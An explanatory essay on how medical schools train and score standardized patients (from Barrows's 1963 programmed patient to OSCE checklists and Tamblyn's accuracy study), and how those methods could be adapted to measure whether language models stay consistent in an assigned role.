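# What standardized patient training teaches about evaluating role consistency in language models

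## Standardized patients and role-playing language models

A standardized patient (SP) is a person trained to portray a patient realistically and repeatably, for teaching or examinations. Medical schools have worked with SPs since the 1960s. If forty candidates are to meet the same patient in an exam, the portrayal must stay consistent, so schools have developed ways to train SPs, score their portrayals and correct them when they depart from the role.

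Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also play roles. They pose as patients, customers or fictional characters on request, and otherwise answer as the assistant character their developers gave them. People who build and test these models want to know how consistently they stay in role. Medical schools' methods could help measure this, but they were developed for one job, portraying patients, and may not suit every role a model plays.

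### The programmed patient

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced the first SP in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* recounts three experiences that led him to the idea. As a chief resident in New York, he worked under a physician who watched every student examine a patient from beginning to end, because nobody else was watching them. Later, he selected patients for the neurology board examination, and one of them complained afterwards about a hostile examinee. The patient had retaliated by moving his Babinski sign (an upward turn of the big toe when the sole is stroked, which points to nerve damage) from one side to the other. The incident showed that a person could produce a neurological finding at will, and that a patient who did so as he pleased could spoil the exam. Finally,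 while Barrows was filming a neurological examination with an artist's model, it occurred to him that he might teach the model to be the patient.

The first such patient was "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. Rose McWilliams played her for third-year students. Barrows based the role on a real patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital and coached McWilliams to show the paralysis, Babinski signs on both sides, partial loss of sensation, blindness in one eye and the original patient's anxiety. He also wrote a checklist on which she recorded what happened with each student.

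Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson, who directed research in medical education at the university, published the method in 1964 as "The Programmed Patient: A Technique for Appraising Student Performance in Clinical Neurology". They intended it for appraising students from the start, as the German position paper *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients* also notes. Many colleagues hated it. One comment on its debut was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", other schools complained to the dean, and people who invited Barrows to lecture on neurology often asked him to leave out the simulated patients.

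The word "standardized" came later, and ASPE (2014), the association of SP educators, traces it to the use of these performers in testing. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) distinguishes a simulated patient, who presents a real patient's symptoms and may vary somewhat, from a standardized patient, who gives every student the same presentation as any colleague playing the role. In practice, educators in the United States tend to call all of them standardized, while educators in Europe and Asia tend to call them all simulated. The abbreviation SP covers both terms.

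### How an OSCE station runs

Most exams that use SPs are objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which candidates rotate through a circuit of timed stations. In older clinical exams, candidates saw real patients, often different ones, and examiners asked whatever questions they liked, so a candidate's mark could depend on which patient the candidate saw. Ronald Harden ran the first OSCE in Dundee in 1972 to remove this element of luck. *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), a guide for medical educators, states that the aim is for grades to vary mainly with the candidates' own performance and hardly at all with anything else. The version Harden set out in 1979 had 18 test stations and two rest stations. Each lasted four and a half minutes, with half a minute between them, for a total of 100 minutes.

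Current exams use the same design with longer stations. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, tests doctors who qualified abroad with an exam called PLAB 2. The GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?* lists 16 scenarios of eight minutes each. An example encounter could place a sample role from Cleland and colleagues in a station of this kind.

The candidate has 90 seconds to read the instructions on the wall outside, then goes in, gives a name and number, and begins. The patient is a hairdresser. Her hands are red, itchy, dry and sore, and the skin is cracking over the joints. She has had this on and off for several years and creams used to help, but the current flare-up has lasted a couple of months, and neither a moisturizer nor a steroid cream borrowed from a friend has helped. Her brief lists further facts under "if asked", including that she had mild eczema as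 a child, washes her hands often, and does not wear rubber gloves at work. She is also embarrassed because she feels her hands look unclean.

After six minutes a voice announces that two minutes remain, and at eight the candidate must leave. The next candidate enters ninety seconds later, and the standardized patient playing the hairdresser starts again. The GMC's *What can you expect at PLAB Part 2 transcript* says the examiner mostly watches and marks in silence, interrupting only if the candidate is about to hurt the patient or has misread the task. The GMC's *A sample OSCE station* divides the marks into data gathering, clinical management and interpersonal skills.

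Her brief is a simple case blueprint, the document that sets out what an SP must present: facts, physical signs, emotion, and what to reveal only when asked. Much of the assessment depends on the "if asked" items. Candidates learn about the gloves only if they ask, and the station is partly designed to identify those who don't. The brief also tells the performer to use her own age, home and family. That is harmless in a classroom, but in a licensing exam with several performers playing the hairdresser in parallel, one with a newborn at home would give candidates something to ask about that one living alone would not.

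### Accuracy, consistency and authenticity

Vu and Barrows (1994), in *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments*, define accuracy as the proportion of essential features that the SP presents correctly in an encounter. The features come from the medical history, the physical examination and the patient's emotional state. Suppose that the examiners reduce the hairdresser to ten:

- the appearance of the hands
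- the on-and-off course over several years
- the earlier success of creams
- the length of this flare-up
- the failure of the two recent creams
- the work with dyes and perm lotion
- the childhood eczema, only if asked
- the frequent washing, only if asked
- the missing gloves, only if asked
- the embarrassment

If one performer wrongly tells every candidate who asks that she always wears gloves, but gets the other nine of the ten features right, her accuracy is 90% and her consistency is perfect. Because she makes the same mistake every time, it is a systematic error. A second performer gets everything right in half of her encounters, but in the other half she forgets the failed creams and mentions the childhood eczema before anyone has asked. Her accuracy also averages 90%, but her errors occur only in some encounters, and if they follow no pattern they are random errors. The first performer's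 mistake deprives every candidate of the same clue to the cause of the rash, while the second performer's errors give some candidates a different case from others, so results again depend partly on luck, which Harden wanted to remove.

Total scores can hide inconsistency, since two encounters may both score nine out of ten with a different feature missing in each. Let *x*(*i*, *j*) equal 1 if the performer presents feature *j* correctly in encounter *i*, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy in encounter *i* is the average of *x*(*i*, *j*) over all features. Checking consistency requires holding *j* fixed and comparing *x*(*i*, *j*) across encounters. Even then, the zeros need a closer look because a performer can get the same feature wrong in several ways.

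Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Yauger, Konopasky and Battista (2020), in *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting*, narrowed a search of ten years of articles to 50, and only six of those explicitly discussed how reliable a simulation is. One of the six distinguishes reproducibility (a single SP performs steadily across interviews) from replicability (several SPs perform the same scenario alike). Another describes consistency as the SPs' sound understanding of the simulation's purpose, which may well cause a steady performance but does not measure one. It is more useful to define consistency plainly as how little the portrayal varies between encounters, performers or points in time, whether or not it is accurate.

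Authenticity is how believable the portrayal is as a real person. Barrows defined the SP as someone coached so accurately that a skilled clinician cannot detect the simulation. (Cleland and colleagues date that definition to 1987 and ASPE to the 1964 paper. The later year is more likely, since the wording already contains the abbreviation "SP".) Researchers have tested this by sending SPs unannounced into doctors' practices. Vu and Barrows report that doctors usually failed to spot them, with detection rates of 2% to 4% where detection occurred; Cleland and colleagues cite a range of 0 to 18%. These rates depend on the arrangements as well as the acting, because doctors spot fewer SPs when they agreed to take part long ago and when the SP carries genuine-looking insurance papers. The test doesn't apply in an OSCE, where everybody knows that the patient is a performer, so authenticity there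 means that a candidate can respond to her as they would to a patient.

A third hairdresser might present all ten features correctly to every candidate, but in a flat voice, reporting her embarrassment as if reading it off a card. She would be 100% accurate and consistent, but unconvincing. Candidates would have little reason to comfort her, so examiners would have little evidence for marking interpersonal skills. Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part of the Swiss federal licensing exam*, treat insufficient authenticity and insufficient standardization as threats to an exam's validity. Too little authenticity makes the task less representative of practice, and too little standardization makes the candidates' tasks less comparable.

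### Personas in language models

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. A persona is a role that the model's output keeps to, and it can arise in two ways.

The simpler way to give a language model a role is to describe it in a prompt. The prompt might say that the model is a hairdresser with sore hands who mentions gloves only if asked. This text is the persona specification, the counterpart of the case blueprint. The other way is to train the model into the role. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it responds as an assistant with a recognizable manner, willing to help with some requests and not with others, even when no prompt describes that character. Some developers publish a description of the character they are aiming for, which is also a persona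 specification, though a looser one than the hairdresser's.

A prompt can give a language model a role that conflicts with the assistant role it was trained for. For example, developers train assistants to be forthcoming, but a model playing a patient who works as a hairdresser in an exam has to withhold some information.

Medical students have noticed something similar in human SPs. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, interviewed 12 students who had worked with human SPs and then had them design a patient driven by a language model. One student complained that the actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague". The students wanted explicit rules, like those in the "if asked" list, for what the model patient reveals and when. Jaundice, for example, should be visible at once, while deeper facts should wait for the right question.

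The study's title describes the third hairdresser's problem in a machine, whose patient dialogue is fluent but feels off. The students also judged realism less by how natural the dialogue sounded than by whether the simulation suited what they were practicing, so a patient for exam rehearsal and a patient for open-ended exploration would need to meet different standards. Gao and colleagues asked a dozen people what they wanted and did not test a working system. Their study gives a reason to score accuracy and authenticity separately in models, but no estimate of how often models fail at either.

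### Instrument or object of measurement

In an OSCE, the role-player is an instrument for measuring the candidate. A language model serves the same purpose when it plays a patient for a student, or an angry customer so that a company can test its support chatbot. But when the company wants to know whether the chatbot itself stays in character through a long conversation, the chatbot is both the role-player and the subject of the test.

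Barrows built the SP method for the first use. Vu and Barrows proposed extending it beyond medicine with standardized clients, judges, teachers, students, parents and customers, all still meant to measure somebody else. The standardized students, for instance, would help assess how well a teacher runs a tutorial.

The two uses call for different standards of failure. An SP's slip matters only if it affects candidates' results. If the SP playing the hairdresser forgets the name of her moisturizer and no mark depends on it, the examiners can ignore the mistake. When an assistant's character is under test, there is no candidate to score, so the evaluation measures the slips themselves.

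Standardized patients and assistants also work under different conditions. An OSCE candidate has eight minutes, a set task and every reason to cooperate. An assistant's users may go on for hours and change the subject at will, and some deliberately try to talk it out of character. A list of ten features works for the hairdresser because her case's writers can roughly predict what candidates will ask. Nobody can write such a list for "honest and even-tempered" across every conversation that might occur, so accuracy can't be calculated as a share of required features, at least until someone chooses a set of situations to test.

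Still, SP programs also assess their own performers, and the methods they use to do so are the best candidates for borrowing. The table pairs the parts of SP work with possible counterparts for models. These pairs are proposals, and the last column lists what a test of each would have to show.

| SP work | Proposed counterpart | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Case blueprint | Persona specification | Raters can agree on whether each specified feature appeared |
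| Encounter | Conversation | Results from short, set conversations hold for long, open ones |
| SP trainer | Developer | Instruction or retraining mends a fault and leaves the rest of the role intact |
| Video rater | LLM judge (a language model that rates another model's output) | The judge's scores match those of trained people |

The distinction between reproducibility and replicability carries over easily in principle. Reproducibility can be tested by giving the same model the same prompt many times, and replicability by giving one prompt to several models. The comparison between SP trainers and model developers seems weaker. An SP trainer prepares a performer for a particular role and can keep working with her until she has learned it. With a model, this work is usually split between a company that trains the default character and someone else, often with no connection to the company,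 who writes the prompt months later. If a model playing a hairdresser keeps volunteering her childhood eczema, the prompt writer can reword the prompt but usually can't change the model's training.

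## How medical schools train people to play the same patient

A standardized patient role is usually based on a real patient. Trainers decide which features of that person's case matter, write them down, find performers who can reproduce them, and rehearse with them until several people can present the same patient. *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence* (Tamblyn, 1989) describes this process for an exam that the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University ran jointly for final-year medical students in 1987 and 1988. The two schools had different trainers and performers, so they needed a written standard for both to follow.

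### From a real case to a blueprint

Committees at the two universities agreed on a list of clinical problems and assigned each problem to a faculty member, who chose an actual patient with it and extracted the essential clinical features. In 1988 the cases ranged from eight features for high blood pressure to 31 for jaundice. Most features were facts from the patient's history. The case of a paralyzed patient was unusual because it had 13 physical signs to get right, as well as 12 facts and one emotion.

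The faculty member also wrote what candidates would read before going in, what they should ask and do, how many points each action earned, and what score they needed to pass. The committees revised the result and called it the case blueprint.

Tamblyn repeats advice from earlier work to base the history on what the patient remembers, because the medical record may differ considerably. For example, a record might give the name and strength of the steroid cream that the hairdresser borrowed, while she would probably just say that it was her friend's.

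### Choosing performers

Trainers look for people of roughly the right age and build. If the case needs a physical sign that nobody can fake, they recruit a patient who has it. Tamblyn collects further advice from earlier programs, nearly all of it based on trainers' experience because hardly anyone had studied the question. Performers need enough stamina to go through the same examination many times in a day. People who hope to get medical help through the role, or to air a grievance about their own care, make poor SPs, and the neurology patient who moved his Babinski sign is an example of what can go wrong.

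Personal experience of the illness can help or hinder a performer. Someone with lower back pain can more easily learn to play a patient with a herniated disc, but a role too close to the performer's own troubles may stir up feelings that spoil the portrayal. Real patients may also be unwell on the day. One project trained three people with chronic illnesses and had to drop all three because their symptoms flared up and their presentations became inconsistent.

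### Rehearsal and approval

Most of the programs that Tamblyn reviewed trained performers by a method Barrows published in 1971. Training took two to four hours on average, usually over two or three sessions, and four to five hours if the role was complex or included physical signs.

The performer learns what the illness is like for the patient, sometimes from a video of the patient or an interview with her. A doctor who has treated her or similar patients takes part in the training. The trainer doesn't teach the performer about the disease, and keeps medical terms out of the role unless the real patient used them. Candidates will ask questions that no script covers, and a performer who understands the patient's point of view can answer as the patient would have. If a question has nothing to do with the case, the performer answers from her own life, as the hairdresser's brief allows. A clinician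 checks the performer's background beforehand for anything that might mislead a candidate.

The trainer and performer also rehearse which facts she should volunteer and which she should give only if asked. They practice her emotional reactions too, so that she knows how to respond if a candidate is kind, brusque or silent.

Manitoba's trainers used Barrows's method, but their written protocols did not say which facts performers should volunteer. In one 1988 case, one performer offered 29% of the essential facts without being asked and another offered 18%. Without a rule for this, Tamblyn could not say which performer was wrong.

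Performers who share a role normally train together to settle such differences before the exam. *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation* describes four professional actresses who spent a full day with a theatre instructor learning to play the same patient as consistently as possible. The patient is a 43-year-old woman who has seen blood on the toilet paper and fears she has bowel cancer, which killed her mother ten years earlier.

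At the end of training in Barrows's method, an experienced clinician who was not involved in the training examines the performer as if she were a new patient and comments on how credible she is. The trainer then reviews the portrayal before each later use.

Some research projects train SPs for much longer. In *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*, which concerns how doctors manage cancer pain, each SP receives 50 hours of training, including three intensive days with trainers from all three sites. The script lists questions a doctor is likely to ask and suitable answers. The researchers also test the roles on clinicians who do not know the study's hypotheses, partly to make sure the SPs do not arouse suspicion.

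### Shared standards

ASPE drew up standards of best practice for SP work between 2013 and 2017. A group of experienced educators, most of them American, settled the contents by rounds of consensus. For role portrayal, educators should:

- go over the objectives, the performers' responsibilities and the format of the session
- discuss and practice the emotions, symptoms and behavior in the role
- teach performers how to handle unexpected questions and behavior
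- make sure that each performer is accurate and consistent, and that performers who share a role match one another
- get performers ready through repeated practice and specific feedback

The standards also recommend that educators base cases on authentic problems, correct any faults that a dry run exposes, let performers turn down a role, and give them time to step out of character afterwards. None of the five portrayal practices specifies training hours or a pass mark, so two programs can follow them all and still prepare their performers quite differently.

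SP educators seem to like this. In *Advancing professionalization in human simulation* (2023), Brem, Hoelzer and colleagues reported interviews with twelve SP educators from six continents, who valued the standards as guidelines they could adapt. One said the standards set the goal and each institution finds its own way to reach it. The interviewees also suggested changes for future versions. Their approval is weak evidence that the standards improve portrayals, because Brem and colleagues asked about usefulness and did not measure performance. Half of the interviewees also belonged to ASPE, and two of the researchers had helped write the standards.

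Switzerland's federal licensing exam needs a more fixed procedure, because five sites hold it at the same time in French and German. According to Schnabel and colleagues, SP educators first spend five days in national meetings agreeing on what each script means and how to perform it. They also film a model performance of every scenario. Local educators then use the videos to train their own performers in two sessions of two hours each, held some time apart.

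The video probably helps most with behavior that is hard to describe. "Winces when the candidate presses the abdomen" could mean anything from a frown to a cry, and performers in Geneva and Zurich might each play it differently. A recording gives them the same wince to copy. Observers later found few departures from the scripts. But Schnabel and colleagues did not compare this protocol with any other, so nobody knows whether the meetings, the videos or the spacing of the sessions kept departures rare.

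### What predicted accuracy in Manitoba

Tamblyn's 1988 study is more informative about causes, because it recorded how performers differed before the exam and then scored their performances. Manitoba examined 98 students that year, and Tamblyn randomly picked 28 of them and taped their encounters in 16 of the 18 cases. The performers in one of the other two cases did not want a genital examination filmed, and those in the other left after the first week. Of the 448 tapes, 383 were good enough to score, and raters compared each of those with the list of essential features for the case.

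Before the exam, the performers had answered questions about their age, acting experience, previous standardized patient work, familiarity with the illness and confidence. The trainer had recorded how long each performer trained, how many sessions a doctor attended, and how well the trainer expected the performer to do.

On average, performers presented 93% of the features correctly, which left limited room for any trait to make a difference. Several traits helped with one type of feature but not another, so the table breaks down the main results by type.

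| Comparison | Facts of the history | Physical signs | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they understood the problem well, against fairly well | 95% against 90% | 73% against 78% | 90% against 83% |
| Had done SP work before, against none | Little difference | 83% against 75% | 94% against 82% |
| Had had the illness or similar symptoms, against neither | Little difference | 75% against 83% | 90% against 82% |
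| Had acted or role-played, against neither | No difference | 96% against 67% | No difference |
| Two training sessions, against one | 95% against 89% | No comparison: all had at least two | 95% against 81% |
| A doctor at one session, against none | No difference | No comparison: all had a doctor at one or more | 97% against 77% |

How well people understood the problem explained only about 5% of the variation in overall accuracy, but that was more than any other trait. The number of features in the case made little difference. Age also made little difference, although trainers had suspected that older people would be less consistent.

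Tamblyn concluded that a doctor's help improved the portrayal of physical signs and emotion but not of the history. The evidence is fairly clear for emotion but weaker for physical signs, because every performer who had signs to show had a doctor at one or more sessions. Accuracy on signs also did not rise steadily with the number of sessions a doctor attended. It was 90% with a doctor at one session, 73% at two and 100% at three.

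The large percentages in the last two columns are also based on few features. Of the 330 features across all cases, only 27 were physical signs and 13 were emotions. A performer with a single emotion to show scores either 0 or 100% on it in each encounter, so one person's habit can change the average a lot. Most performers also played only one case, so low scores caused by a difficult case can be mistaken for weak performance.

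Performers who had three training sessions were less accurate overall than those who had two (92% against 95%), and much less accurate on physical signs (49% against 93%). This is probably because trainers added a third session for people who were struggling or had hard roles. Tamblyn suggested that it might be better to replace such performers or drop the case.

Neither the trainer's confidence in a performer nor the performer's own confidence predicted who would be accurate, and the two correlated only weakly, at 0.24. Performers the trainer had more confidence in did worse on emotion, at 80% against 94%. Performers could not spot their own bad encounters either. They averaged 89% when they gave themselves top marks and 94% when they gave themselves middling marks. Tamblyn thought the trainer's predictions might have failed because Manitoba had no dry run with an independent clinician,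 a step that Barrows's method includes.

Tamblyn grouped the predictors by when a school could act on them. Those available at selection explained 11.8% of the variation in accuracy, those available during training explained 10.1%, and those available only during the exam, such as fatigue and time since training, explained 7.4%. Tamblyn had set thresholds for practical importance beforehand, at 10%, 20% and 30% respectively, and only the selection predictors met theirs.

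A comparison with the previous year also suggests that selection affected accuracy. Manitoba's average accuracy rose by about four points between 1987 and 1988, but the thirteen performers who worked in both years did not improve (94.6%, then 92.5%). Those who performed only in 1988 averaged 93.8%, compared with 85.7% for those who performed only in 1987. Tamblyn inferred that the trainer had become better at choosing people, though nobody had written down the trainer's criteria.

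### Standardization against authenticity

A trainer can make performers more alike by scripting more of what they say, but a scripted line may not fit the question a candidate asks, and the performer sounds as if she is reciting. If the trainer leaves more to the performer, her answers fit the conversation better, but two candidates may learn different things from her.

*AnnaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kühne and colleagues found in 2021 that SPs seemed more realistic if they had not read the detailed role script beforehand. If that holds generally, it is a problem for exams, which depend on detailed scripts. But the finding is about realism, and a performer without a script could be convincing while giving each candidate a different history. Trainers might get some realism and some consistency by having performers learn the facts thoroughly and choose their own wording.

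How much of a performance to leave unscripted depends on its purpose. ASPE's standards place standardized patient work on a continuum, from highly repeatable behavior in high-stakes exams to freer responses to individual learners in teaching. *Online self-administered training for post-traumatic stress disorder treatment providers* describes an assessment that tried to combine the two. Actors played patients in 50-minute telephone calls with three timed segments, one for each treatment skill being tested. The timing and the situation were the same for every provider, but the actors could respond flexibly to what each one did.

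This works best if the flexibility follows rules. Suppose the hairdresser relaxes when a candidate is sympathetic and closes up when a candidate is not. Two candidates then see different behavior, but the difference comes from what they did, which is what the examiners want to measure. If she closes up because she is in a bad mood, the difference comes from luck.

*AnnaAgent*, a system in which a language model plays a person seeking counseling, goes further toward realism. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier simulated clients were too flat because they kept the emotion in their prompt throughout the session, while real clients' feelings rise and fall. Their system predicts an emotion for the client's next reply and then changes it at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. This could help trainee counselors, who need to practice with unpredictable people, but in an exam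 it would make results depend partly on luck, which standardization is supposed to prevent.

### Writing a persona specification as a blueprint

Much of a blueprint can go straight into a prompt. A vague persona prompt might read, "You are a hairdresser with a rash on your hands. Act like a real patient." It leaves out how long she has had the rash, whether she wears gloves, and what she should hold back until asked. The model will fill these gaps with plausible details, which may differ in the next conversation.

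The table shows the prompt rewritten as a blueprint. The facts come from the role that Cleland and colleagues published, while the denials, the exact disclosure conditions and the emotion rules are illustrative additions.

| Part of the specification | Entry for the hairdresser |
|---|---|
| Say at the start | Her hands are red, itchy, dry and sore, and this flare-up has lasted a couple of months |
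| Say in reply to any open question about the rash | It has come and gone for several years; creams used to help; a moisturizer and a friend's steroid cream have not helped this time |
| Say only if asked about her work | She is a hairdresser and handles dyes and perm lotion |
| Say only in reply to a specific question | Mild childhood eczema, if asked about earlier skin trouble; frequent washing, if asked how often her hands get wet; no gloves, if asked about gloves or protecting her hands |
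| Deny if asked | A rash anywhere else, fever, new medicines, anybody at home with the same problem |
| Emotion at the start | Embarrassment at level 1 |
| Changes in emotion | Up one level if the candidate remarks on her hands without sympathy; down one if the candidate acknowledges how hard this must be |

The levels need descriptions, or each reader will have a different idea of what "quite embarrassed" means:

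- **Level 0:** she talks about her hands as freely as about anything else.
- **Level 1:** she mentions once that they look unclean, then answers normally.
- **Level 2:** she apologizes for them repeatedly and gives short answers about work.
- **Level 3:** she says that she is thinking of giving up hairdressing, and tries to change the subject.

Each level describes words, because a model that produces only text cannot hide its hands under the table.

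The disclosure conditions specify when the patient should reveal each fact, which Manitoba's protocols failed to do. If the candidate says "Tell me about your job", the patient should mention the dyes and the perm lotion but not the missing gloves. If the candidate asks "Do you do anything to protect your hands?", the patient should mention the missing gloves, even though the question doesn't include the word. Anyone who reads the transcript can then check whether the patient revealed each fact too early, at the right moment or not at all.

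Denials matter more for a model than for a human SP. A performer whose parents are alive can say so every time she is asked. A model has no life of its own to draw on, so the specification should include a short biography and a rule for everything else, for instance that the patient has no symptoms beyond those listed. A rule to say no to anything outside the script would fail if the candidate asked whether the patient was otherwise healthy, because "no" would imply another illness. A human SP at Manitoba made this mistake in 1987 and gave students further problems to pursue.

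### What a prompt leaves out

A longer prompt still does not amount to rehearsal. An SP whose trainer tells her that she mentioned the gloves too early can remember this at the next encounter, but a model given the same correction normally starts its next conversation without it, unless somebody changes the prompt or stores the correction. Prompt writers can run test conversations and revise the prompt after each one, much as a school revises its script after a dry run, but this improves only the prompt.

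Approval is also harder to carry over to language models. A trainer approves a particular person for a particular role. The nearest equivalent is to approve one version of a model with one prompt and fixed settings, after someone who did not write the prompt has tested the combination. If the provider replaces the model, the approval should lapse even if the prompt is unchanged, just as a school would not assume that a new actress could play the hairdresser because the last one could.

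Manitoba's experience with selecting performers suggests that it may be worth trying the same blueprint on several models before spending days rewording it for one. It is easy to test whether the choice of performer matters as much for models as it seems to have mattered for people.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, is closer to rehearsal because its changes persist across conversations. A developer could train the model on conversations in which the patient withholds certain facts until asked the right question, then test it with questions that were not in the examples. The risk is that the model learns the habits of the patients in its training data instead of those of the patient in the blueprint.

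Wang and colleagues fine-tuned helper models that guide the model playing the client, rather than fine-tuning that model itself. One helper, a fairly small model trained on real counseling conversations, predicts the client's next emotion. Another, trained on examples that three people with a background in psychology had checked, plans how the client's understanding of the problem will develop over a session. After each exchange, a controller determines whether the client should move to the next stage. This is somewhat like a trainer whispering to the performer throughout the encounter. The resulting clients scored better than earlier systems on human-likeness, fidelity to personality and memory of previous sessions. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a client would give two counselors the same facts.

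## Scoring a portrayal against a checklist

To check a performance against a blueprint, someone has to break the blueprint into separate items, watch an encounter and mark each item. Tamblyn developed a procedure for this at Manitoba and Southern Illinois, and most of it also works on transcripts of language model conversations.

### Building the list

Tamblyn's checklists started with the features of the real patient that faculty had identified as essential, including the absence of important symptoms. The researchers then checked the forms and answer keys used to mark students, and added any fact that a student needed from the patient to earn a mark but that faculty had not listed. A performer's mistake about one of these facts can lower a student's score.

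The 1987 checklist for a patient with a sore throat has eleven items: a sore throat for two days, now the worst the patient has ever had; a fever confirmed by thermometer; one chill; difficulty swallowing; not eating; feeling very sick; two days off school; no contact with anyone who has the same problem; no trouble with eyes, ears or chest; and tenderness when the student presses the neck.

Other lists that year ranged from 7 items for a severe allergic reaction to 31 for jaundice. As in 1988, few items were physical signs or emotions. Tamblyn thinks this is probably because doctors usually rely most on the history to reach a diagnosis, and because faculty tend to choose cases without physical signs so they don't have to find patients who have them.

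Some items combine several facts. One item in a pneumonia case covers sharp pain in the left chest, under the arm and in the left side of the back. If a performer leaves out the back pain, the rater can't clearly mark the item right or wrong. Splitting the item in three would make it easier to rate, but the pain would then count three times as much as the patient's cough.

### Seven ratings for each item

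Tamblyn's raters watched a videotape of the encounter and gave every item one of seven ratings. Three are for items that they could not assess:

- the student did not ask about it
- the student did not carry out the examination that would have shown it
- the rater could not see or hear it on the tape

The other four record whether the performer got the item right and what prompted it:

- correct, and the performer volunteered it
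- correct, in reply to a question or an examination
- incorrect, and the performer volunteered it
- incorrect, in reply to a question or an examination

When a performer's answer was unclear, the rater marked it correct. This rule can only raise the score. It was reasonable for poor recordings but is harder to justify for transcripts, which anyone can reread. Someone testing a model could mark unclear replies separately and calculate the score twice, once counting them as correct and once as incorrect.

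Transcripts, like video recordings, can have gaps. If a length limit cuts off the model's reply before it reaches the answer, the rater should treat that checklist item like one that can't be made out on a poor recording.

### The percentage

Tamblyn calculated accuracy in an encounter as follows:

accuracy = 100 × items presented correctly ÷ (all items − items the rater could not assess)

The subtraction matters because a performer can't control what candidates ask. If a candidate never asks the hairdresser about gloves, she is right not to mention them. Counting the item as a failure would penalize her for the candidate's omission, while a success would credit her with an answer she never gave.

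In 1987 raters could not assess 29% of items at Southern Illinois and 32% at Manitoba, nearly always because the student had not asked the question or done the examination. The share was highest for the case of a woman with headaches whose husband abuses her. Her checklist had 26 items, and students had 20 minutes. They left 66% of the items unasked at Southern Illinois and 58% at Manitoba. If those items had stayed in the denominator, a standardized patient who made no mistakes would have scored about 34% at Southern Illinois and 42% at Manitoba, and the difference would have come almost entirely from the students.

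Removing items causes problems too. If candidates tend to skip the questions that performers find hardest, the remaining items will make the performers look too accurate. Tamblyn thought this unlikely, since neither the students nor the performers knew that anyone was checking accuracy. Each mistake also changes the percentage more when fewer items remain. One mistake in five assessed items lowers the score by 20 points, so a score should always be reported with the number of items assessed. People who test models have an advantage because they can write the candidate's questions themselves and make sure that every item comes up in at least some conversations.

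Tamblyn's formula needs a change once a blueprint specifies what the patient must volunteer. Suppose the hairdresser is meant to say at the start that her hands are itchy. If she doesn't, and the candidate never asks, Tamblyn's raters would have marked the item "not asked" and removed it, so the performer's failure would not lower the score. Items the patient must volunteer should therefore stay in the denominator once the moment for them has passed.

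The same ratings also give the percentage of assessed items that the performer volunteered, whether correctly or not. This percentage has no ideal value. In 1987 it ranged, appropriately for each case, from 0% for the woman with headaches to 98% for the allergic reaction, in which a nurse was asking the student for instructions.

Ratings from several encounters also show whether a performer's errors are systematic or random. Tamblyn counted only the encounters in which a rater could assess the item, so telling the two apart requires a reasonable number of such encounters. If only one candidate asks about gloves and the performer answers wrongly, her error counts as systematic by default.

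### A ten-turn example

Suppose a model plays the hairdresser in a conversation of ten turns, each consisting of a candidate's question and the patient's reply. The checklist contains her ten features and two of the denials in her blueprint. An item counts as "on request" only if the question was about it, so anything she says in answer to "What brings you here?" counts as volunteered.

| Item | What the patient did | Rating |
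|---|---|---|
| Red, itchy, dry, sore hands | Described them in turn 1 | Correct, volunteered |
| Flare-up has lasted a couple of months | Said so in turn 1 | Correct, volunteered |
| On and off for several years | Said so in turn 2, when invited to say more about the rash | Correct, volunteered |
| Creams used to help | Said in turn 2 that creams had cleared up earlier flare-ups | Correct, volunteered |
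| Mild childhood eczema | Mentioned it in turn 2, before any question about earlier skin trouble | Correct, volunteered |
| Neither recent cream has helped | Said in turn 3, when asked which creams she had tried, that the moisturizer had done nothing but her friend's steroid cream was working | Incorrect, on request |
| Works with dyes and perm lotion | Said so in turn 4, when asked about her job | Correct, on request |
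| Washes her hands often | Said in turn 5, when asked how often they get wet, that she is always at the sink | Correct, on request |
| No rash anywhere else | Said so in turn 6, when asked | Correct, on request |
| No new medicines | Said in turn 7, when asked how she was sleeping, that the itching woke her every night and she had started taking allergy tablets | Incorrect, volunteered |
| Embarrassment | Said in turn 8, when asked how she felt about her hands, that they looked unclean and it embarrassed her | Correct, on request |
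| Wears no gloves at work | The subject never came up | Not asked |

In turns 9 and 10 the candidate explains a treatment and says goodbye, and the patient agrees and thanks him.

Nine items are correct, two are incorrect, and the one about gloves is excluded, so her accuracy is 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. Including the gloves item would have lowered it to 75%. She volunteered six of the 11 assessed items, or 55%. Her reply about the sink is a little vague, and the rater has given her the benefit of the doubt.

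The childhood eczema is true, but she mentioned it too early. Tamblyn regarded such timing as part of accuracy but had no rule for scoring it. This blueprint has one, so the rater can count the early disclosure as an error, which lowers the score to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. Both figures are worth reporting because a prompt writer who saw only the 73% might start correcting facts when one of the three faults is in the timing.

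The checklist has no item about sleep, so the claim that itching wakes her every night does not affect the score, although it could lead a candidate to think the rash is more severe. To account for this, a rater can add a blank line to the form and list any medically relevant claim the blueprint does not support.

### Scales that fit any case

Writing a new checklist for every case takes time, and scores from different checklists are hard to compare. A score of 90% on a 31-item jaundice case may be harder or easier to reach than 90% on a sore throat case. Several groups have therefore written scales that raters can use unchanged for any role.

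Swiss SP educators developed a checklist called FAIR OSCE between 2011 and 2014 for use across their medical faculties. According to Schnabel and colleagues, its 20 items cover the introduction (three items), the delivery of information (seven), the portrayal (seven) and other matters (three). An observer, usually an SP trainer watching live or on a video feed, scores each item −1 for "do not agree", +1 for "agree" or +2 for "completely agree". The average excludes items that do not apply, much as Tamblyn's formula excludes unasked items.

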